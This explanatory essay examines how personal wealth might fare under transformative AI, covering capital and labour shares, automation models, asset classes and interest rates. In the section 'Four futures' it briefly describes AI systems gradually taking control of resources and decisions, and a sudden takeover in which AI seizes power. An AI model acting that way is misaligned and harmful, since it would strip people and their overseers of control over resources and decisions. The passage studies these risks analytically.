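# How personal wealth fares under transformative AI

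## What personal wealth is and the futures it may meet

Personal wealth is the value of what a person owns minus what they owe. For most families it is a home, a pension and some savings, and for the very rich it is mainly shares in companies. Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work better or more cheaply than people. It would change what these holdings earn and might affect whether their owners keep them.

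Writers disagree widely about how personal wealth will fare. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that without heavy redistribution, the people who are richest when transformative AI arrives, or their heirs, would eventually own almost everything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity as a whole could lose the ability to command resources. Some of this disagreement is about economics, but much of it comes from picturing different futures and using "wealth" in different senses.

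*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) defines transformative AI as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. It also quotes an older definition from the analyst Holden Karnofsky, under which AI is transformative if it brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Full automation, in which no essential task in the economy needs human labour, is a further step. Firms need time to reorganise their work around a new technology, so people could remain employed for years after machines became able to replace them.

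### Wealth as a legal claim

Most personal wealth is a legal claim on future income or future use, and very little of it is a stock of useful goods. A share entitles its holder to part of a company's profits, and a bond entitles its holder to a series of fixed payments. The deed to a house lets the owner live there or rent it out. Even money in a bank account is a debt the bank owes the depositor.

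The price of a claim depends on the income buyers expect from it and on what they could earn elsewhere. If savers can get 5 per cent on safe loans, a claim that pays $10,000 a year for ever sells for about $200,000, because lending $200,000 at 5 per cent brings in the same income. If the going rate rises to 10 per cent, the price falls to $100,000, and the claim's owner is $100,000 poorer on paper even though the payments have not changed.

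A claim can fail for reasons unrelated to interest rates. The income can disappear, as when a competitor takes a company's customers. A government can change the law to tax the income away or to expropriate the asset, which means taking it without the owner's consent. There may also be no owner left to enjoy it. A forecast of high investment returns concerns only the income. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives several reasons for doubting that today's fortunes will last for ever. The first is that AI may kill everyone. Others are that property relations may lose all meaning and that governments may tax the fortunes, which the essay's author finds quite likely.

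### Returns, income shares and inequality

The return on an asset is its owner's gain over a year, from income and any change in price, as a percentage of the asset's value at the start. The real interest rate is the yearly return on lending after inflation. For example, a lender who earns 5 per cent while prices rise by 2 per cent is about 3 per cent better off. Trammell uses "capital" to mean everything productive besides labour, including barbers' scissors, factory equipment, computer chips and robots.

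The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the labour share in the United States has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Trammell puts the historical capital share in developed countries at between 20 and 40 per cent.

These fractions matter because people hold labour far more equally than they hold capital. Everyone has exactly one brain, as Growiec and colleagues put it, whereas capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs. If machines take over the work, income shifts from labour to capital, which is less evenly spread, though the size of the shift depends on how easily capital replaces labour.

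Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and 1 when one person holds everything. It equals the average gap between two people's holdings, taken over all possible pairs, divided by twice the average holding. Trammell gives American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. A coefficient of 0.75 means that the average gap in wealth between two Americans is one and a half times the average American's wealth. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net worth. For shares in listed companies, the coefficient appears to be well over 0.9.

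### Absolute wealth, relative wealth and influence

Absolute wealth is what a fortune can buy, and relative wealth is its share of all wealth. In an ordinary economy the two usually rise together, or at least don't diverge much within a lifetime, but very fast growth could make them diverge.

Suppose a person holds $1 million in a country whose people own $100 trillion between them. Over twenty years the holding grows a hundredfold after inflation, to $100 million, a return of about 26 per cent a year. Over the same period the country's total wealth grows a thousandfold, or about 41 per cent a year. The owner is a hundred times richer in absolute terms, but their share of the country's wealth has fallen by nine tenths, from one part in a hundred million to one part in a billion.

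Whether a smaller share of total wealth matters depends on what the owner wants to buy. Factories can make more medicines and cars, so $100 million buys many of them, but nobody can make more of the world's finest beach. If the price of things in fixed supply keeps pace with total wealth, a person whose share has fallen by nine tenths can afford only a tenth as much of them as before, so the fall in relative wealth also reduces what they can buy in absolute terms.

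People's shares of total wealth need not change. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical in which thousandfold annual returns turn $1 billion into $1 trillion and a thrifty person's $25,000 into $25 million. The billionaire still has 40,000 times as much as the thrifty person.

Influence is the ability to affect what other people, companies and governments do. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts money as one form of power, where power is roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. But money influences people only while they want it and cannot simply take it. Bales distinguishes several ways humans might lose power. One is incapacitation, the loss of the capacity to get food and shelter and build a decent life. Another is disenfranchisement, humanity's loss of its say in the decisions that shape civilisation, which could happen even if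 people still live very comfortably.

### Four futures

What happens to a claim depends heavily on who or what directs the AI. Controlled AI reliably does what some person or institution directs, while uncontrolled AI pursues aims that no human directs. Each has two versions that matter to property owners. These four versions are types rather than forecasts, and a society could move from one to another.

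Under controlled AI with wide ownership, many people own part of the machines through shares, pension funds or the state, and no small group controls the technology. The blog No Set Gauge, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, describes the best case as a much richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Legal claims still hold in this future because courts enforce them and voters choose who writes the law. How much a claim pays depends on the asset and the tax rate.

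Humans may instead have concentrated control of AI, meaning that a small group, such as a company's leaders or a government, directs it. Bales notes that a group of humans might use AI systems to seize power from everyone else, and treats this as a separate danger from AI systems seizing power for themselves. Under concentrated control, a legal claim lasts only as long as the group finds it convenient to honour. Owners outside the group might receive large dividends for years and still have little defence against expropriation.

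People could lose control to AI gradually, without a revolt by machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and governments to hand over decisions one by one, because those that insist on human oversight lose ground to those that do not. In the milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people keep considerable purchasing power while AI systems control a growing share of resources and make a growing share of economic decisions. In a related result, Growiec and colleagues' model of a national economy shows the same inequality among a country's own people whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems collect the gains. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Under gradual loss of control, a legal claim keeps paying but is diluted, meaning that the owner's share shrinks because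 other holdings grow faster. If AI systems later outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, even a claim that pays in full may not cover necessities.

In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize power outright. Experts disagree about whether to take this seriously. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, Yann LeCun has called existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton regard it as a real danger. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, though he thinks the possibility deserves study. After a takeover, no human court can enforce a legal claim, so the claim is worth whatever the AI systems allow, and it is worth nothing to owners who are dead.

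### Owning AI and controlling it

Concentrated ownership, where a few people are entitled to most of the income from AI, can exist without concentrated control, where a few people decide what the AI does, and vice versa.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows how far a company can separate voting power from the right to profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, sets out several classes of stock. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters but no right to any profit. Class T stock, also without economic rights, lets a trust elect a majority of the board, and the trustees are to have no financial interest in the company. Class N shares, which go mainly to business partners, carry the same economic rights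 as the public's shares but no votes, except where the law requires them.

The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that Class A shares together can never hold more than 49.9 per cent of the vote, and that issuing new stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1 per cent. Anthropic told investors that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote, "regardless of how they vote". The seven co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. So most of the profits would go to people with almost no say in how the company runs.

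Such arrangements are common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation that no private person owns controls the commercial company. The foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

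Conversely, it is just as possible for a handful of families to own nearly all of a country's capital while its voters still set the tax rates. Controlling a company's board also gives much less power than controlling a society, because directors remain subject to the law for as long as the state can enforce it.

### Three households

Three hypothetical American households hold these claims in very different mixtures.

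The renter earns $60,000 a year and has no assets, so this household's wealth is zero on paper. But the renter's ability to work is a valuable asset. Thirty more years of that salary, discounted at 5 per cent a year, have a present value of about $920,000. The renter cannot sell this asset or leave it to a child, and full automation could make it worthless. Work also gives the renter influence, through the power to strike or change employers. The renter's only other source of influence is the vote.

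Leaving aside any salary, the homeowner has $300,000 of home equity, which is the value of the house less the mortgage, and $200,000 in an index fund, which holds a small piece of every company on some list. The home equity is three fifths of this wealth and is a claim on use, since the house will shelter the family whatever happens to its price, as long as they can pay the property tax and the remaining mortgage. The index fund is the other two fifths and is a claim on the profits of listed companies, but it gives the family no practical say over them.

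The investor has $1 billion. Of this, $800 million is in private AI companies, whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, and the other $200 million is in listed shares, bonds and property. The investor is 2,000 times as rich as the homeowner but may be no more able to direct an AI company, since a large stake may carry few or no votes.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed its initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $94 billion in all. The homeowner can now buy its shares, and they no longer count towards the investor's private holdings. OpenAI remains private and has delayed its expected listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

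Private holdings are also hard to value, because they have no daily market price and the owner often needs the company's consent to sell. OpenAI sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September 2026 but had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion by December, after investors showed less interest than it had expected. If the investor's whole $800 million were in OpenAI and valued by those targets, the holding would have lost about $86 million in value in under three months, even if no shares had been sold.

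## Whether owners of capital gain when machines replace workers

When a machine replaces a worker, part of the saving goes to the machine's owner and part goes to customers as lower prices. The owner keeps more of the saving when machines are scarce relative to the other things production needs. Economists study this with a production function, a formula for how much an economy can produce from its capital and labour.

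### The production function

The usual choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. In the notation of Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, it is:

Y = A [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital and L is the hours people work. A is total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from given amounts of capital and labour. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily capital replaces labour. When labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital, firms use about σ per cent more capital per worker. If σ is near 0, firms use capital and labour in nearly fixed proportions, and if σ is infinite, they use whichever is cheaper.

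If firms pay for each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is [α/(1 − α)] × (K/L)^ρ. With a starting capital share of one third, this ratio is one half. If capital per worker then rises tenfold while technology stays the same, an elasticity of 0.6 (ρ = −2/3) lowers the ratio to about 0.11 and the capital share to about 10 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5 (ρ = 1/3), the ratio rises to about 1.08 and the capital share to about 52 per cent.

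The share does not tell an owner what each unit of capital earns, as the same example shows:

| After capital per worker rises tenfold | σ = 0.6 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share (33% before) | 10% | 33% | 52% |
| Total income of capital owners, as a multiple of before | 0.46 | 2.15 | 4.13 |
| Income per unit of capital, as a multiple of before | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Hourly wage, as a multiple of before | 2.13 | 2.15 | 1.92 |

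Income per unit of capital falls in every column. At an elasticity of 1.5, owners as a group receive four times as much as before, but they have ten times as much capital, so each unit earns 59 per cent less. An owner who saved nothing and kept the same machines would be poorer, even though the capital share had risen. The renter's pay roughly doubles in all three columns.

Owners also have to replace capital as it wears out. If a machine earns 15 per cent of its value in a year and loses 10 per cent, the owner is left with 5 per cent. A 59 per cent fall in earnings would cut the 15 per cent to about 6 per cent, less than the 10 per cent lost to wear. People would stop saving long before capital had grown tenfold, unless better technology kept the return up.

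### The evidence about the past

Thomas Piketty, in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), argued that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has long been above 1. The rich save more of their income than the poor, and Piketty found that large fortunes also earn higher returns, partly because their owners can pay for better managers. If capital replaces labour easily, this saving raises capital's share of income, and more income goes to the people who already own most of the capital. Inequality then grows until something interrupts it, such as a war or an heir who squanders the fortune.

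In December 2025, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued that Piketty was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies dating from 1961 to 2017, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add that among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.

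Their other evidence is less direct. Most innovations save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, making the robots 1 per cent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. The leading economies have also grown at a fairly steady pace for centuries, whereas if capital could already replace labour without limit, each technical advance could permanently raise the growth rate.

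Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France, which had unusually little capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century. With an elasticity below 1, capital's share of income should have been high in those years, but it was low. Trammell and Patel suggest several reasons, including heavy regulation of capital. They also cite a 2014 analysis by the economist Matthew Rognlie, who left out housing, corrected for depreciation and found that the capital stock and the capital share had moved in opposite directions, as an elasticity below 1 would predict.

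More recent estimates are also below 1. Autor and Kausik get 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries, though the second estimate is imprecise enough that the true value could exceed 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5.

Yet the American labour share has fallen, from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, according to official figures reported by Autor and Kausik. The latest figure Trammell and Patel give is for American businesses outside farming, where the capital share has risen to as much as 44 per cent, leaving about 56 per cent for labour. They note that the capital share of the whole economy is lower and has risen less.

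An elasticity below 1 is compatible with this fall. The elasticity describes what happens when firms acquire more capital while technology stays the same. Automation changes the technology by letting capital do tasks that only people could do before, which raises α in the formula.

Workers can gain from automation even as their share of output shrinks. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it cut labour's share. Their calculation assumes competitive markets. If the share fell because companies gained market power, workers would have lost.

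### Why full automation could reverse the result

Capital has had diminishing returns because it needs people to use it. In Trammell and Patel's example, people have only two hands, so a third hammer is less useful than the first two. As hammers multiply, each one earns less and the people who can swing them earn more. The rich therefore could not keep increasing their share of income by saving, because their saving lowered the return on what they already owned.

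Robots that can operate, repair and build other robots do not need human workers. Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can do all the work, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour will be above 1. Robots will then stay useful as they multiply, and the share of income going to their owners will approach 100 per cent. This will happen if capital is abundant and machines can supply every good and service, or a close substitute for it. Even then, people who still work might earn very high wages.

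If the elasticity is above 1, the return on capital stays above a fixed minimum however much capital accumulates. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 1.5, income per unit of capital keeps falling but never drops below one ninth of its starting level, whereas with an elasticity of 0.6 it falls towards zero. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, if capital started out earning 15 per cent a year, the minimum would be under 2 per cent, far too little to replace worn-out machines. For capital to keep accumulating without limit, automation must also make capital more productive by raising its weight α. As α approaches 1, output becomes proportional to capital, so each new machine adds as much output as the last.

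In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but points out that they leave several of them unstated. For example, people must remain the main owners of capital, and someone must keep respecting their property however large it grows. Otherwise, all income could go to capital while people owned very little of that capital.

### Software, chips and robots

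Even if people keep their property, "capital" covers things that may fare very differently, such as software and the machines it runs on. Growiec and colleagues separate the two with a production function in two levels:

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω]^(1/ω)

Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ)

H is human thinking, AI is the thinking that software does, and S combines them. K is physical capital, including computer chips and robots, and Y is output. The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1, while ω and θ play the same role as ρ in the simpler function. θ is assumed to be negative, which means that production always requires both thinking and physical capital, since a plan achieves nothing until a machine carries it out and the machine can't act without instructions. The value of ω depends on how capable AI is.

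If AI remains a tool, ω is negative and software is useful only alongside people. Growiec and colleagues assume that AI grows faster than human thinking, so software becomes plentiful while people stay scarce. AI's share of income rises at first and then falls towards zero. Workers and owners of physical capital eventually divide the income in stable proportions.

Under partial automation, AI can do some essential tasks alone, and people move into the tasks it cannot do. Output grows much more than when AI is only a tool, and AI's share of income may stay high for longer. But the automated tasks become cheap and spending shifts towards work that still needs people, so the shares end up at the same limits as before. Even very capable AI would not permanently shift income from workers to owners if it left some essential tasks to people.

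Full automation puts ω between 0 and 1. People are no longer essential, and the income shares of labour and AI software both go to zero, leaving all income to physical capital.

The owners of the software eventually lose out because one program can run any number of machines. Suppose a company has 100 robots and a program that runs them all. Another copy of the program adds nothing to output, while another robot adds about 1 per cent. Firms will compete to buy robots, and rival software makers will undercut each other until a program sells for little more than the cost of copying it. This takes time. When capable software first appears, the world already has a large stock of equipment for it to run, so software is the scarce input and its share of income may rise sharply. The size of the rise depends on how much of the existing equipment AI can operate.

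This result depends on machine thinking becoming ever more plentiful relative to hardware. If the two grew at the same rate, as Growiec and colleagues assume elsewhere in their paper, the formulas would give each a constant share. It also depends on competition. Growiec and colleagues describe AI as prone to natural monopoly, and a company with the only capable model could keep charging a high price for it. How the investor's $800 million in private AI companies fares may depend a good deal on whether those companies own chips and robots or only models.

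### Wages and returns during the transition

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study the path to full automation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can.) They divide work into small tasks that take machines different amounts of computation. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. In any task a machine can do, a unit of capital works as well as a unit of labour. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage in one limits how much the others can add to output.

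Labour stays scarce as long as capital per worker exceeds the share of tasks machines can do divided by the share they cannot. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this holds until machines can do about 91 per cent (ten elevenths) of all tasks. Until then, every advance in automation raises the return on capital, because the same machines have more uses. Wages rise at first because the economy becomes more productive, then fall as workers crowd into the few remaining tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages begin to fall when machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, and have fallen by about 85 per cent when machines can do 91 per cent. From that point on, a worker earns the same as an equivalent machine.

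The return on capital settles at a constant equal to productivity, A. More saving no longer pushes it down, because new machines do not need workers. In a simulation where full automation arrives after 20 years, Korinek and Suh's starting values imply that capital initially earns about 16 per cent a year, or 6 per cent after depreciation. By the end, it earns 50 per cent, or 40 per cent after depreciation, and the wage has fallen to about 36 per cent of its starting level.

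On those numbers, the renter's $60,000 salary would fall to about $21,000. If the homeowner's $200,000 index fund earned the average return on capital, its annual earnings would rise from about $12,000 to about $80,000, though not every asset will earn the average. Korinek and Suh chose the values to illustrate the mechanism, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

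If there is no limit to how hard tasks can be, machines never take over all of them, and wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to saving. With the same values, wages keep pace with output as long as the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by less than about 9 per cent a year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still rise, but more slowly than output. Above 18 per cent, they collapse to the machine's level and stay there. In another simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse until around the ninth year, when people have built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

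Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without it, and supplementary otherwise. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while the arts and hospitality may be supplementary. As computing power grows, machines come to do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. No worker can then earn more than the price of the computing power needed to replace them. That price settles at a constant level, so wages stop growing while output continues to rise, and labour's share of income goes to zero.

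Labour could keep most of the income for a long time, until computing power has grown enormously. Restrepo cites estimates of at least 10^16 operations a second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers as of 2023. On those figures, eight billion people have at least 80,000 times the computing power of the world's computers.

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no computing power. Workers could always return to that economy by setting up a zone without AI, so they cannot end up worse off than they were in it. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy where machines do nothing. Workers lose the large premium they earn in between, when machines do much of the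 work but cannot finish it without them.

Restrepo's guarantee fails if workers must compete with the AI economy for land, energy or other limited resources. Such limits can also hurt the owners of machines. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals to their model, the return on capital eventually falls to the minimum savers will accept, and growth stops.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, expects large effects to come late. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he describes tasks as links in a chain, where the weakest link limits the whole. He argues that growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to American data. In their model, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer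 industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) summarises a talk by Jones and Tonetti that gives three outcomes for how income is split between labour and capital. Labour's share goes to zero if machines take over every task, while capital's share goes to zero if some tasks always remain human. In the baseline case, where human tasks dwindle but never fully disappear, capital keeps about a third of income.

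Capital's share of income could vanish even in an economy full of excellent machines. Automating a new task moves income towards capital. But when machines improve at tasks they already do, those tasks become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them. If automation stops before reaching every task, only the second effect remains, and it slowly erodes capital's share.

### Whether some work stays human

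Owners might therefore end up with nearly all income or hardly any, depending on the small amount of work still left to humans. Some tasks may be too hard to automate, and others may stay human because society wants them to. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples of the second kind, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" can keep wages rising even when machines could do everything.

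The usual reply is that high wages encourage automation. Trammell and Patel reason that if the economy keeps growing and labour keeps a fixed share of income, wages must rise without limit, so replacing workers with machines eventually becomes profitable, whatever the machines cost. This is a good argument about tasks that are merely expensive to automate. It does not apply to work that the law reserves for people, such as judging, because spending more on a machine does not meet the legal requirement for a human.

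Customers may prefer a human musician or nurse to a machine that performs just as well. Trammell and Patel answer that the machine's version only has to be close enough to the human one that people do not shift their spending towards the human version as machine-made goods become plentiful. Restrepo doubts that patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI with the skills of the world's best therapists were available at any hour, and thinks more computing power can make up for whatever the machine lacks in human touch.

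But some customers may refuse the machine at any price, and Restrepo's ceiling on wages would not apply to the workers who serve them. If people kept spending a fifth of their income on services that only other people could provide, labour's share could not fall below a fifth, however good the machines became. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution from past data are of little help in predicting this, because customers have not yet been able to choose between a person and a machine for these services.

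### How far the capital share could rise

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, but objects that this is very different from the share reaching 100 per cent. The share might stop at 60 or 70 per cent, a case that Albrecht argues Trammell and Patel skip.

People add to the capital stock only while the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. Depreciation includes obsolescence, which is severe for AI hardware because next year's chips make this year's less valuable. Albrecht thinks total depreciation could be 30 per cent a year. If savers also want 3 per cent for waiting, a new machine has to earn 33 per cent a year. For capital to grow without limit, new machines must keep earning that much however many already exist. If the return drops below 33 per cent, accumulation stops and labour keeps part of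 the income.

That is a demanding condition, but it could hold. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, capital earns 50 per cent a year after full automation, which meets Albrecht's condition. It would not meet it if they had set productivity at 0.3 instead of 0.5. Nobody knows the true figure, because no economy has run without workers. Obsolescence is also less of an obstacle than it looks, because when chips become cheaper, the owners of old ones lose money but each dollar of new saving buys more computing power. Albrecht accepts that cheaper investment would make unlimited growth more likely.

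Labour's share could also fall to zero if machines became perfect substitutes for people, but this route too depends on capital accumulating without limit. Albrecht suggests that perfect substitution could be enough, because it would make labour worthless. In Korinek and Suh's model, however, machines and people are perfect substitutes after full automation, and a person still earns as much as an equivalent machine. Labour's share vanishes only as capital accumulates and machines come to vastly outnumber people.

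In Albrecht's middle case, the wealthy would gain less than the high capital share suggests. Once capital stops accumulating, a new investment earns only the return savers require, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year after depreciation. Owners as a group could take 70 per cent of national income while each earned an ordinary return. Korinek and Suh expect something similar for computing power, which may earn very high returns, perhaps for a long time, until there is enough of it that it earns no more than other capital. People who owned chips before the shortage would do well, but those who bought at the height of the boom might gain nothing.

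## Which assets gain and what today's prices imply

The return on capital in these models is an average over very different assets, such as houses and chip factories. Under full automation, an asset does well if it provides something that stays scarce because demand for it grows and nobody can easily supply more. An asset whose output becomes plentiful does badly, even if the output is very useful, because competition pushes the price down towards the cost of making more.

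| Asset | What it provides | Whether that stays scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary house | Shelter, and closeness to other people | Shelter probably not, if robots can build houses; closeness only if people still want it |
| Land | Space for homes, farms, solar panels and factories | Yes overall, though cheap land is plentiful today |
| Long-term bond | Fixed payments | Irrelevant, since the payments cannot grow |
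| Listed shares | The profits of existing large companies | For some companies, depending on whether AI can replace what they sell |
| Private AI company | AI models, and sometimes computing power | For a while, and longer if it has few rivals |
| Chips | Computing power | Until factories catch up with demand |
| Energy | Electricity and fuel | Power stations can multiply, but good sites and fuel deposits cannot |

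Trammell and Patel think ordinary houses will do badly. A cheap house isn't used to make computers, robots or energy, and the very rich won't want it as a luxury. Most of its price comes from the building, which wears out, or from its closeness to other people, and they expect both to matter less. The bare land is often worth little. For the price of the median American house, a buyer can get more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. This would hurt poorer households, since real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans.

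The case that AI will lower property values is stronger for buildings than for locations. If robots can put up a house cheaply, an existing house cannot sell for much more than the cost of a new one nearby. But nobody can add more land within walking distance of a city centre. People may stop paying for a short commute if they no longer work, but some may still pay to live near their friends. A flat in central Paris might therefore hold its value much better than a suburban house an hour from the office.

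Land could become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) say in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the prices of land and commodities could "skyrocket" if AI can replace labour but cannot replace land or raw materials. They call this assumption highly uncertain. Machines might reduce the need for land, for example by farming indoors or building upwards.

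Chips and energy stay scarce only until supply catches up with demand, since machines can build factories and power stations too. After that, the scarce assets are likely to be those that machines cannot make, such as mineral deposits and sunny land. Trammell and Patel expect most poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones after full automation, but think countries with the natural resources that an automated economy needs most might be an exception. The owner of a data centre may need to move the profits into such resources before the chip shortage ends.

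*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) divides assets into substitutes for AI, which should lose value, and complements to AI, which should gain. A consultancy whose main asset is a well-trained workforce is a substitute, and an electricity company is a complement. An index fund holds both. Trammell and Patel think it safe to assume that an index fund's total dividends will rise, but 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

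### The shift to private companies

The fastest-growing companies may be ones that most people cannot buy shares in. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. They expect AI start-ups to gain even more from automation than listed companies, because founders can design a start-up around AI from the beginning.

They attribute the shift mainly to intangible assets, such as proprietary technology. Outsiders can assess a company's machines more easily than its secret techniques, and publishing a technique would destroy some of its value. A large investor can pay experts to examine the company in private. A thorough examination costs roughly the same for a $10,000 investment as for a $100 million one, so it is worthwhile only for the large investor. Small investors will therefore pay less for the same share,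 which gives companies whose value lies in their technology less reason to list on a stock exchange.

If wealth became extremely concentrated, companies would have another reason to stay private. Companies list their shares publicly to reach a larger pool of savings, but if a few people owned nearly everything, everyone else's savings would be too small to justify the expense of listing.

AI could also reverse the shift. Software that can value a secret technology cheaply would remove much of the large investor's advantage, and could make it practical to pool small savings from millions of people in a fund that buys private shares. Trammell and Patel describe a race between better financial technology and the trends that favour private investors. They doubt that the gap in returns will disappear, and think it even less likely that the poor will ever earn higher returns than the rich.

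For now, the public can still invest in most corporate capital, including some private companies indirectly, because listed companies such as Microsoft own shares in private ones such as OpenAI. AI companies also need so much money that some of them, like Anthropic, have to list. But Anthropic's offering price valued the company at very roughly $1.4 trillion, and the increase in value up to that point had gone to founders, employees and private investors. Index investors can own the company from now on, but they missed that increase, as they have missed the early growth of new industries before.

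### Why expected growth raises interest rates

The price of any long-lasting asset also depends on the real interest rate, which transformative AI could change a great deal. Economists explain this rate as the return people require in order to lend.

Suppose a person consumes C₀ this year and expects to consume C₁ next year. They can lend a dollar now and get back 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate. They value a dollar next year less than a dollar now for three reasons. They are impatient, so they discount the future at a yearly rate ρ. They might not be alive to spend the money, because humanity has a chance δ of going extinct each year. They may also be richer next year, in which case an extra dollar would matter less to them.

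Economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is a person's consumption and γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. If a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1 and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

People lend until the last dollar is worth as much to them now as the repayment will be next year:

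C₀^(−γ) = [(1 − δ)/(1 + ρ)] × (1 + r) × C₁^(−γ)

If consumption grows at a rate g, then C₁ = (1 + g)C₀, and rearranging gives:

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ / (1 − δ)

When the rates are small, this is approximately:

r = ρ + δ + γg

The real interest rate equals people's impatience, plus the yearly chance of extinction, plus expected growth multiplied by how strongly they dislike uneven consumption over time. If the rate were lower, people would want to borrow more than others wanted to lend, and the rate would rise.

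Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1 per cent and γ at 1. With growth of 1 per cent a year and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 2 per cent. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent, the rate would be 31 per cent. A 5 per cent yearly chance of extinction would add about 5 percentage points. Very good and very bad expectations about AI therefore both raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die.

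Higher interest rates reduce the value of existing bonds. A bond that pays $1 in 30 years is worth 1/1.03³⁰, or about 41 cents, when the interest rate is 3 per cent. At 10 per cent it is worth 1/1.10³⁰, or between 5 and 6 cents. An owner who waits will still receive the dollar, but someone who lent 41 cents at 10 per cent instead would have about $7 by then. Short-term bonds carry much less of this risk, because the lender soon gets the money back and can lend it again at the new rate.

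The rule assumes people know how fast consumption will grow. If they are uncertain, they save more as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate. In a common version of the formula, the reduction is ½γ² times the variance of growth. If γ is 2, expected growth of 5 per cent adds 10 points to the interest rate, but uncertainty subtracts 8 points if growth could easily turn out 20 points higher or lower (a standard deviation of 20 points).

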